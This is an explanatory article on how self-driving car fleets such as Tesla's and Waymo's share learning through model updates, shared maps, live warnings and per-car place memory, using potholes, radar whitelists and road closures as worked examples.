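# How self-driving cars learn from each other, and whether they remember road hazards

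## Four ways one car's experience can reach another

A self-driving car uses software to do some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating, based on data from cameras and other sensors. Companies build or operate these cars in fleets, large numbers of vehicles that run the same software, and use recordings from many of the cars to change how all of them drive. Engineers call this fleet learning. The cars mostly do not share their experiences instantly, although the term can suggest that they do.

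Cars in the same fleet share data, almost always through the company's servers rather than directly with each other. Most of what they send goes toward improving general driving skill. A car can know in advance about a particular hazard, such as a pothole outside a certain house or a lane that closed this morning, only if engineers have built a place to store that information and a way for the car to look it up.

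### The parts of a driving system

Sensors supply the raw measurements. Waymo, Google's sister company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities and fits its cars with three main kinds. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar captures three-dimensional shape by measuring distance with laser light, cameras read street signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog or dust. Tesla, which sells its driving software to ordinary car owners, relies on cameras. Motion sensors can also detect the jolt when a car hits a deep hole, whether or not a camera caught the hole beforehand.

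Perception is the software that turns these measurements into a description of the scene, such as a cyclist, a kerb, or a dark patch in the lane that may be a hole or a shadow. Localisation works out where the car is. Satellite positioning works poorly in tunnels and between tall buildings, so many systems also match sensor readings against a detailed map. A stored pothole location is of little use to a car that cannot tell which lane it is in. Planning then chooses a path and a speed.

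Companies divide up these jobs differently. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which encoders process the inputs and pass the results to a decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path. Tesla merged the steps further. *Version 2024.15.15* (2024), a copy of Tesla's release notes from Tessie, a service for Tesla owners, describes replacing more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets with a single neural network trained on millions of video clips.

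A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. These usually stay fixed while the car drives, so hitting a pothole doesn't change them. The car gets new weights only when the company sends an over-the-air update, a software download by mobile network or Wi-Fi.

In supervised driver assistance, which engineers class as Level 2, the software drives but a person must watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. Tesla's product for private owners, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, is a Level 2 system, and Tesla states in its release notes that FSD "does not make your vehicle autonomous". In a driverless service, Level 4, nobody in the car has to supervise, and the service runs only in areas and conditions its operator has approved. This difference affects how companies find mistakes. When a supervising driver takes over (an intervention), the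 company gets a sign that something went wrong. A driverless operator needs other methods. Waymo uses a separate piece of software, the Critic, to search its drives for poor behaviour, along with feedback from riders and local communities.

### The four routes

A model update is a new version of the driving network, trained centrally and sent to every car. Waymo describes a typical cycle, in which automated systems flag moments worth studying, the company extracts the relevant data, software labels it, and engineers retrain the models. The new version then has to pass simulation and a safety review. Waymo (2023) wrote that a single update can sometimes resolve a problem from a couple of weeks earlier, which is probably fast for this process. Tesla owners had waited about a year for a significant update when version 14 of FSD arrived in October 2025, according to Electrek's *Tesla releases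 FSD v14, first major update in a year* (2025).

A shared map is a stored description of roads that every car in the fleet downloads and can help correct. The most detailed sort, the HD map, records lanes, kerbs, signs and signals to within centimetres. It gives the car a prior, which is an expectation of what is at a place before its sensors detect anything there. If the sensors then detect something different, the car can report it. Waymo (2020) described cars that detect a changed road, reroute, and pass the information to the operations centre and the rest of the fleet in real time, with the mapping team checking some changes before the fleet gets them. However, a map can only share the kinds of feature it is designed to record. Waymo tells its riders that its maps highlight road profiles, traffic lights and other fixed features. It is unclear whether that includes potholes, and a map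 without a category for potholes cannot record one.

Live warnings are messages sent to nearby vehicles about a hazard at a given position, such as a navigation app's alert about an object on the road ahead. A warning needs little more than a position, a hazard type and a time, so it can travel quickly and pass between companies that share neither maps nor driving software. Of the four methods, live warnings stay useful for the shortest time, and they depend on someone to confirm or withdraw them.

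Finally, a car may keep its own memory of places. The examples on sale are modest. In Tesla's version 15, which reached early users in November 2026, if a driver twice overrides the car's slowing for a speed camera, the car remembers the preference at that camera, as Nedelea reported in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*. An earlier 2026 release keeps the owner's preferred parking position for each destination, according to Tessie's *Version 2026.20.10*. This kind of memory serves the car that keeps it and need not benefit any other, but it belongs in the comparison because many people mean this when they ask whether a car "remembers" a road.

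| Route | What it stores | Where | Who receives it | Typical delay | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model update | General skill, in the form of weights | Company servers, with a copy in each car | The whole fleet | Weeks to months | No single entry to delete; new weights replace the old |
| Shared map | Road features tied to positions | Company servers, with copies in cars | Cars driving in the mapped area | Near real time for some changes, longer where staff check them | A correction overwrites the entry |
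| Live warning | Hazard type, position and time | A message service | Vehicles nearby | Seconds to minutes | It expires, or users report the hazard gone |
| One car's place memory | Preferences or events tied to a place | The car or its owner's account | The same car | None; ready for the next visit | A new choice overwrites it, or the owner erases it |

### One pothole, followed through the day

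Suppose a car drops a wheel into a deep pothole on Mill Street at 8 a.m. Its cameras record the approach, its motion sensors record the jolt, and its localisation software can locate the jolt to within a lane. What information about the pothole will the next car in the same fleet have?

At 8:05 the second car has gained nothing new through the model route. It runs the same weights as the first car, so if the network missed the hole in that light and from that angle, the second car is likely to miss it for the same reason, whereas two human drivers would make different mistakes. The shared map helps only if it has a category for road damage and accepts one car's report without confirmation. Any memory of potholes the first car may have stays in that car.

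The last way is a live warning, and parts of it already exist. *Partnering with Waze to help cities patch their potholes* (2026) announced a pilot in which Waymo's cars detect potholes through perception and physical feedback, and the navigation app Waze alerts its users as they approach one. Those users can confirm the report. Waymo had found about 500 potholes in the five metropolitan areas where the pilot began, a small number for places the size of Los Angeles and Phoenix. It gave no figure for the time between a car hitting a pothole and Waze sending an alert. Waymo named city and state road departments and Waze users as recipients of the reports. It did not mention its own cars steering around the listed potholes, so a Waze user may get a warning about Mill Street that the next robotaxi does not act on.

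By the next morning, a short-lived live warning has expired unless other road users kept confirming it. The shared map has had a day to collect more recorded drives along the same stretch. If twenty cars crossed that spot and fifteen recorded a jolt, the company can be far more confident that there is a hole than it was at 8:05, and it can locate the hole more precisely. Staff have also had time to look into it. But if a road crew filled the hole overnight and nobody has removed the map entry, cars will slow down for smooth asphalt. The first car, back on its daily commute, could in principle use its own records to brake before the hole, although the place memories described in Tesla's recent releases concern parking and speed cameras.

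The model route takes effect only with the next software release, perhaps some weeks later. If the company uploaded the clip from Mill Street and included it in training, every car in the fleet may then be slightly better at recognising potholes, both on Mill Street and in a city where the fleet has never driven. This training doesn't give any car a record of the pothole on Mill Street. That hole may well be gone by then, but the cars can still use the skill to recognise others.

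### Why training on potholes does not record where they are

Consider how the training works. Engineers assemble examples, each consisting of sensor data and a desired answer: here is an image, and these pixels are a pothole. (A network that produces steering directly gets the path a good driver took instead.) The training program measures the network's error on each example and nudges the weights to make the errors smaller. In its simplest form one step of this is

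new weights = old weights − η × (1/N) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

where N is the number of examples in the step, each g is the gradient for one example, meaning the direction in weight space that would increase the error on that example fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. With a thousand potholes in the sum, Mill Street contributes one thousandth of the average.

Averaging preserves what the examples have in common. Most potholes have a ragged edge, a change of texture and a shadow under the near lip, so the gradients for those features tend to point the same way and add up. The blue shopfront behind the Mill Street pothole appears in only one example out of a thousand, and the gradients from different backgrounds point in different directions and largely cancel. The usual training task also doesn't reward storing a pothole's location. If coordinates appear in neither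 the input nor the desired answer, a network that stored them would score no better.

Even if a trace of Mill Street did survive in the weights, nobody could look it up. With a map, the software supplies a position and gets back whatever is stored for it. Weights are not indexed by position, so the car cannot use them to look up what lies two hundred metres ahead, and an engineer who hears that the crew has filled the hole cannot find the entry and delete it. Some networks do memorise familiar places from their scenery to a degree, but this is a by-product, and no one can rely on it to retain a particular pothole.

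A database has the opposite strengths. One report is enough to create an entry, the entry is exact, and deleting it removes the information completely. But an entry only helps at the location it describes. A fleet that has a perfect list of yesterday's potholes but can't recognise a pothole will drive into one that opened overnight.

### Detecting a hazard and remembering it

A car detects a hazard by recognising it from current sensor data, and remembers one by retrieving a record that a person or machine made earlier. A car can have either ability without the other, and both are separate from the planning software's decision whether to respond to the hazard.

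Tesla's history with potholes shows that cars can share a memory of rough roads and still be unable to avoid potholes. In February 2020, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, answered "Yes" to a proposal for small maps of potholes that its cars would share, Teslarati reported. A narrower version arrived in 2022. Cars with adaptive suspension could download rough-road data generated by other Teslas and adjust their ride height in advance, according to the release note in Not Tesla App's *Tesla will now scan for potholes and detect rough road segments*. Four years later, FSD still could not avoid potholes, according to Electrek's *Tesla FSD can soon avoid potholes, says Elon Musk*, published at the end of August 2026. Electrek argued that Tesla should have solved the problem by now, partly because its cars had been scanning roads for potholes for years. But a record that is good enough for raising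 the suspension may not show where in the lane the hole is, and it does not by itself improve the network's ability to detect unrecorded holes.

Tesla then released version 15, which it says detects potholes and debris more reliably. The size of the improvement is hard to judge. Nedelea noted that even the release's headline claim, a 25-fold drop in critical interventions, came without a baseline. Version 15's navigation also "learns" from the routes other Teslas take at the start and end of a trip. Here "learns" means gaining information about particular places, rather than improving the network's ability to detect hazards.

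Waymo also blurs the distinction between mapping and training. It has reasonably called its maps "like memory", but in the same account it said that it uses rare scenes recorded by its mapping vehicles both to build the map and to train its networks. Its example was the Fashion District of Los Angeles, where hundreds of mannequins outside the shops could be mistaken for pedestrians about to cross. Training on those scenes should help a car tell a mannequin from a person on any street, whereas marking the shopfronts on a map would help only on those blocks, and only until the shopkeepers moved the mannequins.

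When a company announces that its fleet has learned about a hazard, it could mean that the cars can detect that kind of hazard or that they have a record of where it is. If the cars avoid a pothole that none of them has met before, they are detecting it. But if another car hit a pothole an hour ago and rainwater now hides it from the sensors, only a stored record, or a warning made from one, can help.

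## How Tesla trains one driving model on footage from customers' cars

In October 2015 Tesla switched on Autopilot, its new software for steering and changing lanes. A reporter asked Elon Musk how it differed from what other carmakers were building, and he answered, "When one car learns something, they all learn it" (Fehrenbacher, 2015, *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car*). He also said each driver who used Autopilot became, in effect, an "expert trainer".

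Fehrenbacher went on to describe a slower process. Cars sent data to Tesla wirelessly, and Tesla trained its algorithms on the data, tested them and put them into upcoming software. Musk was roughly right about who benefits, but his sentence is misleading about how, because even the car that supplied an example has to wait for the next update. Tesla has since replaced most of the software involved, but the steps still happen in the same order.

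### From a moment on the road to a new release

Most of the public detail comes from two people. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's computer-vision team, explained the process in talks between 2019 and 2021, when Autopilot still combined dozens of separate networks. Ashok Elluswamy, who now leads Tesla's AI team, has described the current design, a single network that turns camera video into steering and acceleration. Karpathy's account of the data is fuller, but parts of it may be out of date. CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reported that he called the process a "data engine loop", in which Tesla builds a dataset, trains the network, deploys it, finds its errors, and adds them to the dataset.

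The loop starts with triggers, the rules or small models in the car that select which moments to record and upload. In 2021 Tesla had 221 hand-written triggers running on its fleet, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed. Karpathy gave the example of stop signs partly hidden by branches or other objects. Tesla had too few pictures of them, so it sent a rough detector to the fleet and got back tens of thousands of new examples, as DeepLearning.AI recounted in *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*. The detector only had to find likely candidates, which Tesla could then sort and use to train a better network.

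Elluswamy listed the current methods in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), a talk at a computer-vision conference. Tesla still uses explicit triggers, along with small neural networks that detect particular scenarios. It also compares the model's predictions with what then happened. A large gap suggests that the moment contains something the model has yet to learn.

Shadow mode provides many of these comparisons. Tesla runs a network in the car without letting it control anything and logs its mistakes, according to a 2021 account of Tesla's training computer by the chipmaker NVIDIA. If the driver brakes when the shadow network would have kept going, Tesla can examine the disagreement. The disagreement alone doesn't show whether the driver or the network was wrong, since the driver may have braked for no reason. Shadow mode also can't show what would have happened if the car had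 followed the software's choice, because the driver was in control.

At a Tesla event in 2019, Musk said the network was watching and learning both when Autopilot was on and when it was off, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019). But the car itself was only collecting data for later training.

Next, the car uploads a clip. In 2021 a typical clip for labelling lasted 45 seconds to a minute and included video, satellite positions, wheel-based distance measurements and motion-sensor readings, CleanTechnica (2021) reported. Some clips came from customers' cars and others from Tesla's engineering cars. (Who at Tesla can watch them is a privacy question in its own right.)

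The clips then need labels, which are the answers the model should learn to give. Tesla automated much of the labelling by using its servers to run networks that were too large or slow for a car. Karpathy said the networks from one such project were "too raw to run in the car" but fed into the automatic labellers (quoted in Electrek, 2021). Tesla also used human labellers and readings from the radar units its cars had at the time.

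An automatic labeller also has the advantage of hindsight. If a van in the next lane starts to drift, a car on the road has to predict whether it will cut in. A program processing the recording can check the footage from four seconds later and label the earlier frames according to what the van did. Some labels for the single network take even less work to produce, because the recording already contains the driver's steering and braking.

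Tesla first trains the model to imitate human driving. It then adds reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions, is scored on the results, and shifts towards actions that score well. The clearest public evidence linking this stage to the fleet is in the release notes for FSD version 14.3.2, copied in Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9.8* (2026). Tesla credits better handling of complicated traffic lights to training on hard examples "sourced from the Tesla fleet". It collected rare events from the fleet to improve handling of objects that hang or lean into the car's path. For small animals, it focused on harder examples and added rewards for acting early.

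Tesla can test a new version of FSD by rerunning old failures. Elluswamy described a second neural network that acts as a simulator. Given the recent past and an action, it generates the video that all eight cameras would record next. In one example, an earlier version of FSD had passed too close to a pedestrian. The engineers put a newer version into the same scene and found that it moved over much sooner. They can also edit a recording, for instance to make a car swerve across when it had actually stayed in its lane.

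Finally, Tesla sends out the release, but not to every car at once. Early builds of version 15 were running in Tesla's driverless taxis by July 2026, according to *特斯拉FSD v15早期版本已上路，Robotaxi车队率先搭载* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The first customers got version 15 about four months later. Cars with Tesla's older computer, Hardware 3, are not expected to get it at all. They received a reduced form of version 14 instead, so not all Teslas learn the same things, even after the wait.

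Because the weights stay fixed between releases, a driver could correct FSD at the same junction every morning for a month without changing how the network responds there. Besides the computing power that training requires, safety is a reason to keep the weights fixed. Tesla tests each set of weights before shipping it, and if every car adjusted its own, more than a million cars would each be running a version nobody had tested.

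Tesla has not disclosed how many clips it uploads, how large its current training set is, or what share of that set comes from customers. When a driver takes over, version 14.3.2 displays a prompt for the reason, and Tesla tells owners that answering helps improve the software. Tesla doesn't promise that each correction will become a training example, and most probably don't, given how much footage it must discard.

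Besides customers' footage, Tesla used millions of internet videos to train version 15, specifically the part that interprets camera images, according to the release notes summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *特斯拉FSD V15首批推送* (2026).

### What 500 years of driving a day amounts to

Tesla's fleet can supply the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, Elluswamy wrote in October 2025, as reported in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. That is about 4.4 million hours. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of safety data compiled for European regulators, lists about 36 billion miles driven in North America and Europe in 2025, nearly all of them with a person driving. Covering that distance in 4.4 million hours a day would mean an average speed of 20 to 30 miles an hour, allowing for a last quarter that looks incomplete, which is believable for mixed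 traffic.

So the 500 years seem to be roughly all the driving that Tesla's customers do. Tesla could draw on any of that driving but doesn't receive all of it, and Elluswamy said it was more than Tesla could ever store. The training set that Karpathy described in 2021 held about a million ten-second clips, according to NVIDIA. That is less than four months of video, and the 2025 fleet drove that much in about a minute. Tesla's current training set is surely larger, but choosing what to keep is still the most important step.

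A large fleet is most useful for learning about rare events. If a ladder slid off the truck ahead once in every million miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter this about once in 83 years, so most drivers never would. Tesla's customers drove nearly 2 billion miles on FSD in North America in 2025, counting only cars with the newer computer, Hardware 4. Over that distance, they would encounter a falling ladder about 2,000 times.

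Tesla gets only the cases that a trigger catches, however. If the trigger misses nine in ten, 2,000 events become 200 clips.

| The event happens once in | Times in 2 billion FSD miles | Clips if the trigger catches one in ten | Average wait for one car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 20,000 | 2,000 | 8 years |
| 1 million miles | 2,000 | 200 | 83 years |
| 100 million miles | 20 | 2 | 8,300 years |

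Two hundred clips may be enough to test a new version but are few for training one. Tesla can collect more by running the same trigger while people drive manually, which is how the rare scenes in Elluswamy's 2025 talk were recorded. North American customers drove about 25 billion miles manually that year in cars with active safety features. At the same rates, those miles would add 2,500 clips.

The trigger can also fire by mistake. If it does so only once every 10,000 miles, 2 billion miles of driving will produce 200,000 useless clips alongside the 200 good ones. A person or a larger network then has to find the one clip in a thousand that shows a ladder. A stricter trigger would cut the false alarms but would probably miss more ladders too.

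The nine in ten cases that the trigger misses are also unlikely to be random. A trigger built from daytime examples will tend to catch ladders in daylight, so the collection grows fastest in the conditions it already covers well. Improving the trigger between rounds, as Karpathy's team did, helps with this. If the next trigger catches half of all cases, FSD driving will yield 1,000 clips a year instead of 200, with the same number of cars.

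### How much more data helps

Tesla doesn't publish how its network improves as the training set grows. The best public measurements come from Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a study of a model that predicts how road users will move over the next 11 seconds. The study used 447,000 hours (5.6 million miles) of driving, all with Waymo's safety drivers at the wheel, which is as many hours as Tesla's customers drive in an afternoon.

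The team trained 84 models of different sizes, on seven budgets of computing power. Error fell along a curve of the form

L(C) = a·C^b + L∞

where C is the computing power spent on training, b is a negative number, and L∞ is a floor that more computing doesn't lower. On such a curve, each tenfold increase in computing removes the same fraction of the error above the floor. If the first tenfold step halved that error (an invented figure, for illustration), the second would remove only a quarter of the original amount and the third an eighth.

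The researchers also worked out how to divide a computing budget between model size and training examples. The best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of examples as C^0.44, where C is the computing power used for training. With ten times the computing power, the best model would therefore be about 4.3 times larger and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best models were also around 50 times smaller than language models trained on the same budget, and needed more data for their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model has to train on a lot of it to encounter the less common situations.

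The error in their results was already levelling off towards a minimum. Some error may be unavoidable, since nobody can fully predict what a pedestrian will do. But the researchers suspect other causes, among them the limited size of the dataset, overlap between examples, and the use of simplified scene descriptions instead of camera images. If they are right, a company with more varied data and raw video could reduce the error further.

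Lower prediction error does not guarantee better driving, because a car that acts on its predictions can drift into situations that no recording contains. Elluswamy warned in 2025 that a model trained on a lot of human driving can look excellent when compared with recordings and still drive poorly. Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo tested their models by letting them drive in simulation, where failures also fell as computing grew. They think earlier studies found a weaker link between prediction error and driving quality because those studies compared models of different designs, whereas they changed only the scale. Their result is compatible with Elluswamy's warning. They counted a run as a failure if the model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver, a Waymo employee, had made, so their measure partly rewards driving like that employee.

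The researchers also left out the Waymo car's own path and trained only on the other road users it had observed. Ten miles of this observation helped as much as two to three miles of demonstration. The result bears on Tesla's method because it shows that a fleet can learn from the cars around it as well as from its own drivers, although all of the observations came from Waymo's vehicles.

It is still unproven that the largest fleet wins. In IEEE Spectrum's 2021 article *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, the machine-learning researcher Kilian Weinberger described Tesla's strategy as a bet that vast amounts of video would beat the smaller amounts of lidar data its rivals collected. By July 2026, Tesla's taxis had driven about 380,000 miles without supervision, Elluswamy said in remarks quoted by IT之家. Waymo, with far fewer cars, had passed 200 million. Waymo's progress shows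 that a company can get a long way without as much data as Tesla has, but the gap is weak evidence about the value of data alone, because Waymo also uses lidar and detailed maps and started its driverless service years earlier.

Tesla's approach has worked more clearly in new places. In the conference talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy said Tesla had no Chinese data when it first released the software in China, and he played clips of FSD driving on narrow mountain roads there. Tesla chose which clips to show, but a system that depended on having seen each road before could not have produced them.

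### Bad habits, lost skills and slow updates

A network that imitates people can also learn their faults. Tesla told the European regulators that its network imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans", which implies that it filters out the rest, but it has not explained how it tells good driving from bad. Elluswamy said in 2026 that some human drivers are dangerous and "do horrible things for no good reason". Reinforcement learning can partly correct for this, because it can penalise a habit however common it is among drivers. Version 14.3.2 reduced what Tesla called "minor tailgating behaviors". Tesla did not attribute them to imitation, though that is an obvious possible cause.

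Speeding is a harder case because Tesla defends it. The company asked European regulators to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to match surrounding traffic. Tesla reported on 708 randomly chosen European samples in which the car was over the limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, it drove no faster than the median car nearby. That is decent evidence that FSD keeps pace with traffic, even when other cars are speeding, as one would expect from a system that copies people. But the samples include only moments when the car was already speeding, so they don't show how often FSD speeds.

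Retraining can also make the software worse at something it used to do well, because all the network's skills share the same weights. Extra training on animals in the road might, for instance, make the car brake for plastic bags. Elluswamy calls this the "whack-a-mole problem". His answer is to train a large enough network on all the data together, instead of patching one fault at a time, and to catch remaining faults before release.

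Replaying old failures is only part of that check. If the previous version handled a junction perfectly, the junction won't be in a database of failures, and a new mistake there could go unnoticed. Tesla therefore also needs a test set that covers ordinary and unusual driving in sensible proportions. Elluswamy said that Tesla builds one and that the work is tedious. Tesla doesn't publish the results, so an owner who thinks an update has made the car worse at roundabouts can't find out whether Tesla's tests found the same problem.

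This testing takes time. About 13 months passed between the first releases of versions 14 and 15. Smaller updates came in between, but owners could not always tell what was in them. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla FSD V14.3.13 rolls out with unchanged release notes* (2026) reported that version 14.3.13 arrived in October 2026 with the same release notes as the version before it. Tesla had listed pothole avoidance as an upcoming improvement in April, seven months before version 15. Such a delay is tolerable for a general skill, and rushing an update to more than a million cars would be risky.

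### What Tesla's safety figures can show

Tesla has published figures meant to show that the loop makes its cars safer. Elluswamy said in 2026 that driving with FSD was twice as safe as driving a Tesla by hand with its active safety features on, based on more than 10 billion miles. In the *Article 39* data, the rate of major collisions was 40 to 69% lower with FSD than in that comparison group, depending on the type of road.

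Tesla acknowledges in the same document that it did not adjust for traffic density, weather, time of day or how complicated the situation was. Drivers choose when to use FSD, so if they switch it off in snow or around roadworks, the hardest miles count as manual driving and FSD looks better than it is. The figures also cover the software together with a person who is watching it and can take over, so they are reasonable evidence that this combination does well where people choose to use it, but much weaker evidence about the software alone.

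Tesla's 25-fold safety claim for version 15 has no baseline. Electrek estimated that the new version drives about 50,000 miles between critical interventions, which implies about 2,000 miles for the earlier software (Faisal, 2026, *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*). 凤凰网 added that a 25-fold drop in interventions would not mean a 25-fold drop in crashes, because a driver who takes over usually prevents a crash.

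If the estimate is right, drivers' interventions also give Tesla fewer examples of the software's mistakes as it improves. At one critical intervention every 2,000 miles, 2 billion miles of FSD driving would include a million interventions, compared with 40,000 at one every 50,000 miles. Tesla then has to rely more on triggers and simulation to find the remaining mistakes.

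## What Tesla's cars remember about particular places

The weights of Tesla's driving network stay fixed between updates, so Tesla has to build any memory of places separately. It has tried several times since 2015. Tesla released some of these features to customers but never released others, which Musk only mentioned in replies on social media.

### Bridges that the radar could ignore

One early example dates from September 2016, when Teslas still used a forward radar. Metal reflects radar strongly, and even a small curved piece can look like a large, dangerous object. Tesla's example, reported in Fortune (2016), was the concave bottom of a soda can lying on the road. Overhead signs and bridges also caused problems. Where the road dips before a bridge, the bridge is straight ahead of the car. Tesla explained in a post, copied in Tech Insider's *Upgrading Autopilot*, that neither its navigation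 data nor the GPS height reading was accurate enough to show whether the car would pass underneath. By the time the car was close enough for the road's slope to change, it would be too late to brake.

Tesla's answer was a "geocoded whitelist", a list of positions where cars could ignore a stationary radar object. At first the cars would only note where signs, bridges and similar objects were. Each car's computer would then compare when it would have braked with what the driver did, and upload the result to Tesla's database. If several cars drove safely past an object, with Autopilot on or off, Tesla would add the object to the list. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, the cars would start to brake mildly on radar alone, even if the camera had not detected anything ahead.

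This reasoning works well for a bridge. If the radar detects something solid at the same coordinates every day, and drivers keep passing without hitting it, the object must be above or beside the road, and nobody has to label it by hand. The list also made the radar more useful everywhere else, because Tesla could let its cars brake for an unexplained echo without braking at every bridge.

The danger is that something else can later occupy a listed position. The Drive said the list was meant to help the car tell an overhead sign, which it can ignore, from a truck crossing its path. But a truck that stops under a listed sign sends back an echo from nearly the same place as the sign. If the software discards echoes from there, it discards the truck's too, and the car has to rely on its camera.

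More safe passes don't remove this risk. Suppose stopped traffic blocks the lane under a certain sign for one car in a hundred. The chance that five cars in a row all find it clear is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, so five safe passes are very weak evidence. Tesla would need about 300 in a row to be 95% confident that the lane was blocked for fewer than one car in a hundred. Even then, it would only know that the lane is usually clear, and emergency braking is needed for the rare times when it's blocked. A safer list would also store the normal echo at each spot, so the car could still brake if the echo came back stronger or from closer by. It is unclear whether Tesla's list did this.

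Tesla's engineers had reason to worry about confusing trucks with signs. In May 2016 Joshua Brown died when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a trailer crossing the road. Tesla gave US Senate staff two theories, according to a press report quoted in *Tesla Learning is Oxymoronic*, a post on flyingpenguin, a blog critical of the company. Either the cameras and radar both missed the trailer, or the cameras missed it and the computer dismissed the radar signal as false, possibly mistaking the trailer for an overpass or a sign. The whitelist did not exist yet, so the crash is not evidence against it. According to Tech.co's *Elon Musk on Tesla’s Autopilot 8.0*, Musk said Tesla believed the new software would have saved Brown because it made much more use of radar. That is plausible on an open stretch of road, but less so if the trailer is directly under a sign on the whitelist.

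Tesla announced the data collection as part of its next software release. It is harder to establish how much the list later changed braking in customers' cars. Tesla decided in 2021 to drop radar and rely on cameras, IEEE Spectrum reported, and it later extended the camera-only software to older models, according to ArenaEV. Cars running that software can't use a list of radar echoes.

### Rough roads and the promised pothole maps

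Musk has made two separate promises about potholes, and Tesla could keep either without keeping the other. In April 2019 he answered "Definitely" when asked about avoiding potholes, which requires the car to recognise a hole and steer around it but not to remember it. In February 2020 he agreed to shared "micro maps", a form of place memory that Reto Siegrist, a Twitter user in Switzerland, had proposed. According to Teslarati, these would record potholes and other changes that ordinary maps leave out.

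The closest thing Tesla has shipped to a shared memory of road hazards is its 2022 rough-road map, which records the road surface so that cars with adaptive suspension can adjust their ride height in advance. It is unclear how many roads the map covers today, or how quickly Tesla removes a road from it after repairs.

Raising the suspension needs much less precision than steering around a hole. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers about 13 metres a second, so if the stored position is wrong by ten metres along the road, the car rises less than a second too early or too late. Tesla can allow for this by raising it well in advance. To steer around a hole half a metre wide, the car has to know the hole's side-to-side position to within 20 or 30 centimetres. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, which is more than the width of a lane.

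A map made from jolts would also miss some of the worst potholes. Drivers swerve around a hole they can see, so their cars record a smooth ride. If nearly everyone avoids it, the data will show a good road with an occasional violent bump. Tesla could correct for this by also recording swerves, but the 2022 release note mentioned only rough-road data.

Musk addressed potholes again at the end of August 2026, replying "coming soon" to a user who had written that he would just like his car to avoid them, according to Electrek's *Tesla FSD can soon avoid potholes*. Electrek was unsure whether FSD failed to see the holes or saw them and did not move over. A map of potholes would help only with the first problem, because planning software that does not treat a hole as worth avoiding will not steer around it even if the map gives its position in advance.

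In his 2026 reply, as in 2019, Musk promised that the cars would avoid hazards, but he did not mention shared maps. Tesla does not appear to have released the micro-maps he agreed to in 2020, unless the suspension feature counts.

### Closed roads and speed limits

Tesla has made more progress with closed roads. In December 2024 it shipped "dynamic routing around road closures". Tessie's *Version 2024.39.15* (2024) reproduces the release notes for FSD version 13.2.1, which list the feature and state that closures are shown along an affected route "when they are detected by the fleet". This is the clearest case of one Tesla's experience changing another's route without new model weights.

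A closure is easier to share than a pothole. It affects a whole street, so a rough position is enough, and cars can respond by taking another road. How soon the system can learn of a closure depends on how many Teslas pass. Suppose a crew closes a street that 20 Teslas a day normally use, arriving at random around the clock. The first would arrive after 72 minutes on average. If Tesla waits for a second car to confirm the closure, the average delay doubles to almost two and a half hours. On a main road with 2,000 Teslas a day, two cars would arrive in about a minute and a half on average.

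The release note doesn't explain how the fleet detects a closure. Cameras might recognise barriers and signs, or Tesla's servers might identify a street where cars keep leaving their planned route. The second method could wrongly flag a long queue as a closure. Tesla also gave no rule for marking a street as open again. A reopening is harder to detect once the software has routed every Tesla around the street.

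A hacker known as Green found that Teslas also report the speed limits they detect and their actual speeds to Tesla's map service every two minutes, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla Hacker Reveals How Maps Are Augmented with Fleet Data Between Updates*. The service can then refresh only the parts of the map that a car needs. So Tesla's cars were already correcting a shared map well before Tesla announced it would make its own.

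### Why Tesla started making its own maps

By 2026, much of owners' trouble with FSD came from poor information about places. Electrek's *Tesla teases new FSD features* quoted Musk as saying in June that parking at the destination was "by far the biggest reason people now intervene". A writer at Teslarati said he usually interrupted FSD because its navigation was wrong.

Fritz Hasler, a Tesla owner in Wisconsin, reported in CleanTechnica's *What Tesla “Full Self Driving” V14 Still Can’t Do* that his new Model Y displayed a Costco store as an empty field three years after the store had opened. The car also sometimes couldn't find his driveway, and in Iron Mountain, Michigan, it drove straight on from a lane marked for right turns. Hasler suspected that the map lacked turn lanes, but the cameras could also have missed the arrow painted on the road. The Costco is a better example because any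 Tesla that parked there during those three years had produced evidence that the field was now a car park, yet Hasler's map still hadn't changed.

The map on his screen came from Google. According to IT之家's *特斯拉确认正自研AI地图，将随FSD v15逐步推送* (2026), Google supplies Tesla's base map, street data, satellite pictures, points of interest and traffic information, while Tesla writes the navigation app and calculates the routes. Teslarati reported that Tesla also used TomTom, OpenStreetMap and data from its own fleet, and blamed some of the errors on conflicts between these sources. In China, Tesla has used maps from the internet company Baidu since 2020, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

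On Tesla's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, a shareholder's written question described mapping as something that "continues to be a problem" for FSD, with speed limits, parking and typical routes the biggest issues. He asked why Tesla relied on other companies' maps. Elluswamy agreed. "We shouldn't be depending on external people's maps," he said, as Lambert reported in *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD* (2026). He said Tesla was building its own maps, with a new AI-based system for mapping and navigation that would draw on what the whole fleet learns. It would also learn individual drivers' preferences and accept spoken instructions. The system would handle the start and end of trips in version 15, then take over the rest of navigation in the following months.

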